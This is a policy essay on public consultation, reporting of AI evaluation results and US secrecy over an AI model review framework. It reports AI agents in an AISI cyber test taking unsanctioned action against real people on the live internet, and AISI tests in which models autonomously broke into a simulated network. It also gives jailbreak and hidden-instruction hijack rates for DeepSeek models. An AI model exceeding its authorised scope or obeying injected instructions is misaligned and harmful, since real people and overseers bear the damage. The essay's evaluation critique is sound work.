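Supporters of public consultation argue that people will accept a decision they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it. Some critics reply that officials ignore what they hear, and others that the loudest groups take the process over. Both criticisms have some support here. Participants in "GM Nation?" expected ministers to ignore them, and the maize decision gave them some reason to think so. But the participants were also far more hostile to GM food than the country as a whole, so a government that did what they wanted would have been following a determined minority. In the American case, the risk was that supporters of the research would dominate, since officials designed the consultation mainly around the scientists whose work they had paused.

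Much of this trouble comes from treating a consultation as a vote. Once a government reports that 86 per cent of participants rejected GM food, it has to either act on the figure or explain it away, and explaining it away looks bad. A consultation is useful when it brings up facts or arguments that officials had missed. For example, one person who tells them that atrazine is about to leave the market contributes more than a thousand people who send identical postcards.

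A government can answer the charge that it ignored people only by showing how it considered what they said. When it announces the decision, it should list the main points people made and say what it changed because of each, or why it changed nothing. This takes little work compared with holding the meetings. It also exposes a sham consultation fairly quickly, because officials who had already made up their minds will struggle to name anything they changed.

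If ministers have already decided that a product must come off the market today, it would be dishonest to ask the public whether to withdraw it. They should say that the decision has been made and consult on the conditions for the product's return.

NIH has a chance to consult properly on its draft laboratory safety policy, which is separate from the funding ban. It wrote the draft after six regional listening sessions and published it in August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. Anyone will be able to compare the final policy with the draft and the comments to see what changed.

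## Reporting test results so that outsiders can judge them

For years, anyone could watch Japan's nuclear regulator discuss the earthquake figures for the Hamaoka plant, but they couldn't see how the power company had chosen them. A good test report shows outsiders how the testers got their numbers and what those numbers don't cover. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a fairly good one in December 2026, about two OpenAI models that broke into a simulated company network. AISI disclosed a mistake in its setup that had made the attack easier. Companies have often told readers less. When researchers checked three company reports from 2025, they found no sample question for any of the tests on chemical and biological weapons.

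### What a test report should contain

The fictional agency that suspended Heron 3 announced that the model gave usable help in 62 of 200 attempts. A critic would want to know much more before relying on that figure. The table lists what a full report should state, with an entry for Heron in each row.

| What to state | Why readers need it | Entry for Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Companies update models often, so a result can soon be out of date | The version on public release on 1 March |
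| Question asked | It limits what anyone can claim from the result | Can an ordinary user get help with attacking a water-treatment plant? |
| Tasks | Readers can judge whether the tasks resemble the real danger | 200 different requests, written by two water engineers |
| Effort to draw out the best performance | A half-hearted attempt makes a model look safe | Testers practised the method for a day on other requests |
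| Safeguards on or off | Each setting answers a different question | On, as for the public |
| Number of trials | A few trials can mislead by luck | One attempt per request, fixed in advance |
| Spread of results | A single figure looks more certain than it is | 31 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 25 to 38 |
| Baseline | A score means little without a comparison | Three rival models: 0, 1 and 3 out of 200. No human comparison yet |
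| What was not tested | Readers may otherwise assume that the test covered everything | Other languages, long conversations, and whether the help would work at a real plant |
| Who paid, and who had a stake | Money and access can influence what testers look for | The agency paid. Larkfield gave free access and had no say over the text |
| Bearing on the decision | A result can't show how much risk is acceptable | A separate note explains how much risk we accept, and why |

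Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance, for example by rewording the prompts, giving the model better tools or letting it run for longer. If evaluators skip this work, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model can't do the task or that it needed better prompts, better tools or more time.

A government considering a pause needs test results with the model's safeguards on, which show what a member of the public could get from it today, and with them off, which show what someone could get by breaking the safeguards or stealing the model. It should never present results from tests with the safeguards off as though they had been on, because that would make the product on sale look more dangerous than it is.

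### Standards for reporting

In *STREAM*, a reporting standard from August 2025, researchers turned much of this into a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their standard covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

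- the threat: what danger the test relates to, what result would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer
- the test: how many questions it has, who or what graded the answers, and whether graders agreed
- elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get good answers
- performance: averages, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
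- the baseline: how human experts did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison
- interpretation: the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how much better models may soon do, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement among them

The question about time is useful because companies often test models in a hurry just before a launch. A reader who learns that staff had two days to interpret a worrying result can take that into account.

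McCaslin and colleagues point out that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. A company could therefore get full marks for honestly describing a poor test. That is still useful, because outsiders could then see that the test was poor.

The US government's guidance comes from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026 CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff. Researchers at Princeton responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which presents their findings on the reliability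 of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

A separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, addresses uncertainty in test scores. An AI model's score on a test only estimates how it would do on all the similar questions that testers might have asked. NIST used results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate this wider accuracy and measure how hard each question is. In many cases, the statistical model gave a more precise range for this accuracy than current methods did.

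In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, built on the NIST draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they design a test and to refer to it in their report. If they adjust the prompts, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. They should also check any automatic grader against human judgements on a sample of answers.

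The group left out safeguard testing, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, although it notes that much of its advice also applies to agents. Its guidance would therefore have done little to settle the June 2026 dispute over a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and how much the bypass mattered.

### How far companies comply

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. To limit bias, two of them usually graded each test separately, all three then settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. The reports came out before STREAM did, so a low mark doesn't mean that a company broke a promise.

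Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, which left 23 to count. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly for some test, and eight fully. No report met the other seven. This combined score flatters the companies, because it takes the best example of each practice from anywhere in the three reports. Individual tests did worse:

| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
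|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one test on laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 for another on biological risk |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would prove the company's conclusion wrong. A sample question should be easy to add. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons only in general terms, so a reader couldn't tell whether it required the model to recall facts or to plan. A company could publish one question with the dangerous parts removed and keep the rest secret.

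The o3 report shows that the choice of test format can hide a model's improvement. On a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI did say which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet recommended the harder one. But most readers wouldn't guess that the easier format might conceal an improvement.

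Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken one of the tests in a harder format. The comparison with experts would matter far more to anyone deciding whether to pause the model than Gemini's lead over its predecessor.

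### CAISI on DeepSeek

In autumn 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the DeepSeek versions as R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. Naming the versions matters because R1 was by then about eight months old.

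The security results were striking. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports these figures:

- DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests in tests of jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards), against 8 per cent for the American models.
- Malicious instructions hidden from the user were 12 times more likely to hijack R1-0528 than the American models.
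- DeepSeek's models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

The first figure is informative because it gives both rates. Without them, "twelve times more likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 96 per cent against 8 per cent. A business could perhaps tolerate a rate of 12 per cent, but certainly not 96 per cent.

A fair comparison also has to treat open and closed models alike. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 run on company servers, where the company can add filters. If testers compare a bare downloaded model with a hosted one, part of the gap in results comes from the hosting. The gap matters to a business choosing between the two, but is weak evidence that Chinese developers train less secure models than American ones. The fairest way to test that claim is to compare DeepSeek's models with an open American model.

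CAISI's choice of questions is also open to criticism. A test for one government's narratives will naturally find more of them in models from that country, and it can't measure how often American models repeat misleading claims from elsewhere. NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also reports security alongside performance, cost and adoption. A model isn't more dangerous because it costs more or writes worse software, so readers who want to know about safety have to pick the security findings out of what is partly a sales comparison.

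The government had a stake in the outcome. CAISI carried out the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which aims both to assess foreign AI and to keep America in the lead. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department runs CAISI, called relying on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". That stake doesn't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to be explained by presentation. But the technical findings would be more persuasive if CAISI published them separately from the Secretary's political conclusion.

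CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards reached the public in much less detail. Anthropic briefly quoted CAISI's researchers, but the quotation doesn't include how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded. According to NIST, CAISI has also run a joint exercise with AISI, its British counterpart. Joint work is a useful check because AISI has less reason to favour American companies.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

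On 1 December 2026 AISI published its results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model had to take control of the research part of the network without human help, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

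GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. (These are medians, so half the runs took longer.)

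AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as success in "every completed run". The word "completed" matters because a reader who counted the interrupted run as a failure would get 11 out of 12. AISI's wording is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers need the counts to make that choice themselves. The counts also show how small the sample is. By the same arithmetic as for Heron's safeguards, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

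AISI disclosed a long list of test conditions, which Zorz summarises. They push the result in different directions:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Shows what the models can do, not what the public can get from them |
| The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responding to the attack | Made the attack easier |
| One Windows security feature was off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 | Made the attack easier |
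| A router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones | Made the attack easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old leftover systems | Could go either way |
| The models had a limited budget and no human guidance | Made the attack harder than it might be for a skilled criminal with the same model |

The router error is the most awkward item on the list. AISI meant the models to break in from outside, but the error let them skip a stage. The result therefore can't show that they would have completed the whole attack as AISI designed it. Fixing the router and rerunning the test would show how much the error mattered.

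The comparison with the older model is more reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the error alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. A baseline is especially valuable because it can keep part of a result valid when a fault affects every model equally.

AISI also put the most important limitation in the short abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where a hurried reader would see it. It warns there that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards engaged, "e.g. in public deployment". A journalist who read only the abstract would still have known not to write that anyone with a subscription could get these results.

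AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may matter more to most companies than what a model does alone. It also needed OpenAI's cooperation, since only OpenAI could supply versions without safeguards. An institute that depends on companies for access has some reason to please them, so its reports should state the terms of that access, including whether the company could ask for changes.

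There is some evidence that AISI will publish bad news about itself. On 28 July 2026 its staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. They found that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later, with a full technical report. The failure was serious, but disclosing it promptly gives outsiders a better reason to believe AISI's other reports than a general promise of openness would.

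An earlier AISI test shows how two accurate summaries of the same runs can leave different impressions. The Last Ones is a simpler simulated attack with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps. The success rate alone suggests that the model usually fails, while the average suggests that it can do most of the attack. AISI published both figures, which readers need to judge the result.

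### One try or every try

The choice of scoring rule can change the message even more. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote the questions in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and asked each question six times.

They then scored the same answers in several ways. The usual score is the share of tries that are correct. A much stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The most lenient is the chance that at least one of those 16 answers is correct.

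| Model | At least one of 16 tries | Single try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.8% | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on single tries and by 29 points on the strict score.

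A small example shows why the gap opens up. Suppose a model answers the four questions in a family six times each and makes one mistake in the 24 answers. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96 per cent. Three of the questions have perfect records, so any four of their answers are all correct. The fourth has five correct answers out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and five of them avoid the mistake:

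1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 1/3

One slip therefore leaves the model with 96 per cent on one score and 33 per cent on the other.

Testers should choose the score that fits the danger, since neither is more accurate in general. For a dangerous ability, "at least once" is usually the right rule, because an attacker who can keep trying needs the model to succeed only once. A hospital that relies on a model to read charts needs it to be right every time, and a safeguard also needs to work every time. A company that reports a dangerous ability by its average score makes the model look safer than it is when an attacker can retry.

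Kelly and colleagues report most of the benchmark's limits. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the scores don't apply to easy questions in general. Individual people answered the original questions correctly 91 per cent of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how often one person would get all 16 right, so the strict score has no human baseline.

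The researchers work for Google, tested Google's models alongside its rivals' and used a Google model as the grader. They had an Anthropic model review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3 per cent of them as possibly right. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent. Only Anthropic's models refused any questions. The rule is defensible, because a model shouldn't refuse a task like counting mugs. It did little to change the rankings, which outsiders can check only because the researchers published both figures.

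### Why a result does not settle the decision

AISI's results show what the Astra models can do without safeguards. OpenAI's own tests partly cover how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

People who want the model released and people who want it stopped can both cite these results accurately. The share of requests getting through fell from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent, but that is still about one in twelve, and the model behind the safeguards is now far more capable. OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the share of real attacks that succeed may be lower than 8.5 per cent. Better data on this would narrow the disagreement but not settle it.

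More testing cannot settle the remaining disagreement, which is about values. The same abilities that help a criminal break into a network help a company find its weak points first. Someone has to decide how much harm from attacks to accept for that benefit, and how to weigh a small chance of disaster against many minor gains. The people who benefit from a release may not be the ones who suffer from an attack.

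Setting a threshold in advance still requires this judgement, because someone has to choose the number. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of that choice to the Secretary of Commerce, since it defines how large a catastrophe must be but sets no figure for its probability. A Secretary who suspended a model would therefore have to explain what probability is too high.

It seems better for testers to sign the findings and for an accountable official to sign the judgement about whether those findings justify a pause. Testers understand the results best, which is a reason to let them make that judgement too. But they may be tempted to adjust a score if they know that a high one will shut a product down and that they will have to defend the shutdown. Knowing how a model behaves also gives them no special authority over how much danger other people should live with.

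For Heron 3, the agency could publish the test result separately from the director's judgement about it. The testers would write, "With its safeguards on, Heron 3 gave usable help in 31 per cent of our attempts." The director would write, "I will not accept more than 1 per cent, because an attack could leave a town without safe water and the residents never agreed to that risk." A reader who thinks 5 per cent would be tolerable can accept the test result and still dispute the director's limit.

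## Deciding what to withhold and accounting for it

The agency that suspended Heron 3 can publish how often the safeguards failed, but it would be reckless to publish the prompts that defeated them. Most files on a dangerous technology contain some details that should stay secret, and officials can easily use them as a reason to withhold everything else. In October 2026 a White House office withheld all 60 pages it had found about the government's new system for reviewing AI models, including rules that officials had already gone over with the companies.

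### What each ground can justify

Governments mostly rely on six grounds for secrecy, and each of them covers less than officials tend to claim.

| Ground | What it can justify withholding | What officials can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Help to an attacker | Working instructions, such as prompts that defeat a safeguard | That the fault exists, how serious it is, and how many attempts succeeded |
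| Intelligence sources | Who gave a warning, and details that would identify them | The conclusion, and how confident officials are in it |
| Trade secrets | A product's design, or a firm's customer list | Failure rates and other findings about safety |
| Personal data | Names of patients, informants and junior staff | Totals, job titles and qualifications |
| Live test questions | The exact questions | The method, the pass mark and an old question as a sample |
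| Candid internal advice | Drafts, and opinions that officials gave before the decision | The decision, the facts behind it and the final reasons |

Several of these reasons for withholding information weaken with time. A description of a flaw is little use to an attacker once firms have repaired every affected product, and a test question needs no protection after testers stop using it. But an informant's name may need protecting for decades.

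Of the reasons for withholding evidence, protecting intelligence is the hardest for outsiders to check, because explaining why a source is sensitive can reveal the source. Trade secrets are easier to separate from the rest of the material. The FDA, for example, leaves them out of the drug rejection letters it publishes.

Candid advice is the most contested category of withheld material. In a letter refusing a request for records, the Office of the Secretary of Defense (2025) described such advice as internal documents that form part of a decision and contain "subjective evaluations". Officials who expect to see their doubts in a newspaper may stop writing them down, as Swedish officials learned to do. That risk justifies withholding the frank opinions in a junior analyst's e-mail, but not the facts in it or the policy that resulted. It also doesn't justify withholding how members of a public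 advisory board voted, since they vote in an official role and should expect people to know.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of scientists each made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped pay for both projects. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent one to *Nature*. The US government asked the NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, whether the journals should publish the papers.

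In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would meanwhile find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers back while the argument went on.

Supporters of leaving out the details argued that nobody can take back a published method. A flu pandemic could kill millions, so even a small chance of misuse might outweigh the benefits of publishing them. Opponents replied that laboratories tracking bird flu in the wild needed the details to recognise a dangerous virus. They also doubted that the details would stay secret, because many people had already read the manuscripts and a skilled laboratory might work out the missing details from the conclusions.

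The plan for restricted access then failed. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and how to stop them from passing the papers on. Countries that supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories could also reasonably object if they couldn't see the results. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly flu researchers and health officials, who concluded that publishing the full papers later would be better than publishing partial versions at once.

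The board met again in late March to consider revised manuscripts. Earlier accounts had left many people believing that the ferrets infected through the air had died, and Fouchier's revision made it clearer that they had not. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence for it.

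The board had some good reasons to change its mind, since it had clearer manuscripts and new arguments about the benefits for tracking the virus. But it no longer had a realistic middle option. Michael Osterholm, one of its members, complained that the organisers had biased the March meeting towards publication. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but that is weak evidence because the risk was always thought to be small. A government that wants to publish part of a document and share the rest with selected readers should set up the system for choosing those readers before it needs one.

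### The American framework for testing AI models

The Trump administration had to make a similar choice about its own rules in 2026. On 2 June, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had crossed it.

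They also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. Under it, a company could give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. The order classifies the measuring process but not the framework. It also says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. The public would therefore see fewer test results.

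On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the official wouldn't describe the contents. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the officials did not intend to publish it. When Semafor asked why, the White House gave no reason, although officials were planning a public event to promote the framework.

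Much of the outline leaked within hours. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but that it does not clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models such as DeepSeek's. During the government's review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

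### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued them. The group requested the text of the framework, the legal authority behind it, the companies taking part and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house the government set up in July to work with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the group does not want the classified tests or thresholds.

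The group argued that it needed the records within weeks. Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on, which were due to expire on 30 September. New AI models were also already going through the secret review. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) adds that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Only one of the four agencies had given a substantive response by then, and it said it would need more than the usual 20 days because of "limited resources".

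The White House science office released the first records, totaling 132 pages, in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible in them except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then narrowed the request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made that month.

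The refusal came on 30 October with a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. (The name comes from a 1973 court case.) Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the contents:

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
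| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers national security, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, including legal advice and communications with the president. Exemption 3 covers material that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The government said it could not release any part of any record.

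The index lists nothing described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, one of the four things Protect Democracy had asked for. It lists only the May draft as a record of the legal authority for both programmes. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes a draft from that month that allowed the government 90 days' access instead of 30, though this may not be the draft the index lists.

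### How strong the government's grounds are

As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims. In such cases the agency must justify what it withholds, and courts read the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another dispute.

The government's strongest case is for withholding the May draft, because it is an early version of a policy and contains legal advice, both of which Exemption 5 is meant to protect. But if a draft is the only record of the programmes' legal basis, withholding it leaves the public not knowing what that basis is. The government could state the basis in a paragraph without releasing any advice.

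It also has a reasonable case for withholding the names of the trusted partners. According to the index, they come from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private. The names might also show hackers which banks and hospitals have early access to the best defensive tools and which don't. But neither reason explains why officials can't publish the number of partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them.

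The claims over the framework itself look weaker. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) held that agencies can use Exemption 1 for properly classified information, but the official's remark in August implied that the framework wasn't classified. Perhaps a few lines were, or perhaps officials classified it later, which the rules allow with senior approval. The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase may just be loose wording, but it doesn't quite match any of the three classification levels, which refer to damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage.

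Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because it mainly protects advice given before a decision, and the White House had called the framework complete. The government could argue that communications with the president stay private even after a decision. But a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar argument in 2013 and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely as settled policy. The 2015 law protects cyber-threat information that companies share with the government, so it isn't obvious how it would cover rules that officials wrote.

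The hardest claim to believe is that officials can't release any of the seven pages. If the framework mentions a secret threshold, they could black out the number and release the rest. Protect Democracy (2026) had asked the agencies to state how much of each document was exempt and how the exempt parts were spread through it. Their answer would have helped test this claim.

A judge can read the records in private or order a better index. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a better index after the CIA withheld in full 19 documents that were already public. The person suing had filed copies in the same case.

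### Criticism and defence of the secrecy

People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have criticised the secrecy in similar terms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should hide details that would help with a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It also warns that people will suspect cronyism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

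Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants stricter rules, reached the same conclusion. ARI's president, Brad Carson, compares AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation (ARI, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

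Some critics worry more about abuse of power. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before, so nobody should assume it is acting in good faith. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* raises the concern that companies could develop harmful AI abilities, and governments could use them, without the public finding out.

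Nolan reports that smaller companies that make open models fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Semafor also found concern that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer their models for a review they know so little about, which would defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme.

*Reed's view*, in Semafor, partly defends the government. It agrees that secret tests don't inspire confidence and that nobody approves drugs or cars that way. But it compares AI testing to aviation in the 1920s and suggests that officials don't yet have much of a method to hide. That may well be true, but if so, publishing the framework would be more embarrassing than dangerous, and avoiding embarrassment isn't a legitimate reason for secrecy.

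A better defence is that a company could build a model just below the threshold if it knew exactly where the threshold lay. This is a good reason to keep the threshold and the test questions secret, but not to hide the framework from everyone except the big AI companies, which are best placed to exploit it.

### Ways to publish part of a file

Officials have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

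| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with a stated reason | Readers can see where the gaps are and how big they are | Officials can black out far too much |
| Public summary with a classified annex | Readers get a coherent account | Officials can leave the doubts in the annex |
| Delayed release | Readers eventually get the full text | It may arrive after the decision it concerns |
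| Criteria without test items | Firms know the rules, and outsiders can argue with them | Vague criteria are little help, and precise ones invite firms to aim only at what they measure |
| Cleared outside readers | Somebody independent checks the secret part | The public must trust the readers, whom the government usually picks |

Redaction works best when each removed passage has its own label, such as "prompt that defeats the filter, 40 words". A single reason for a whole file, or an exemption number beside a black page, lets officials redact without considering each passage. The FRONTIER Act's rule that the Secretary describe and justify what is withheld would help prevent this.

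A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, based on a secret assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the secret version's qualifications and played down disagreements between agencies. Readers couldn't know this because they weren't allowed to see the secret version. An agency that publishes a summary should therefore include the main doubts and dissents, even if it has to leave out the evidence for them.

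Delaying publication is most convincing when officials set the publication date at the start. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details whether or not the maker is ready. This deadline puts useful pressure on the maker, whereas a promise to publish "when it is safe" gives nobody much reason to hurry. A repair may prove harder than expected, so the agency should be able to extend the deadline once, in public and with reasons.

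The US government already publishes some criteria while keeping the tests behind them secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that export rules for computer chips use public measures such as processor speed. It proposes a similar public screen for AI models, based on computing power or ability, so that developers can tell whether they face a review while the detailed tests stay classified. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but a small company could at least use it to check whether its model would be reviewed.

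Outside readers with security clearance are the best safeguard for material that must stay secret for a long time. In 2016 the British government asked David Anderson, a lawyer who independently reviewed its terrorism laws, whether the intelligence agencies needed their powers to collect data in bulk. Anderson and a small cleared team read secret case files and then published their conclusions. They found that the need for three of the powers was proven, but that the need for the fourth, which involved hacking into devices, was not yet. Anderson's willingness to disappoint the government on the fourth power makes the findings on the other three more believable.

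Such readers should say publicly whether the summary is consistent with the secret part, whether it includes any serious doubts raised there, and whether the agency has released as much as it safely can. Readers who may only answer yes or no are still useful, provided that the agency can't stop them from answering no.

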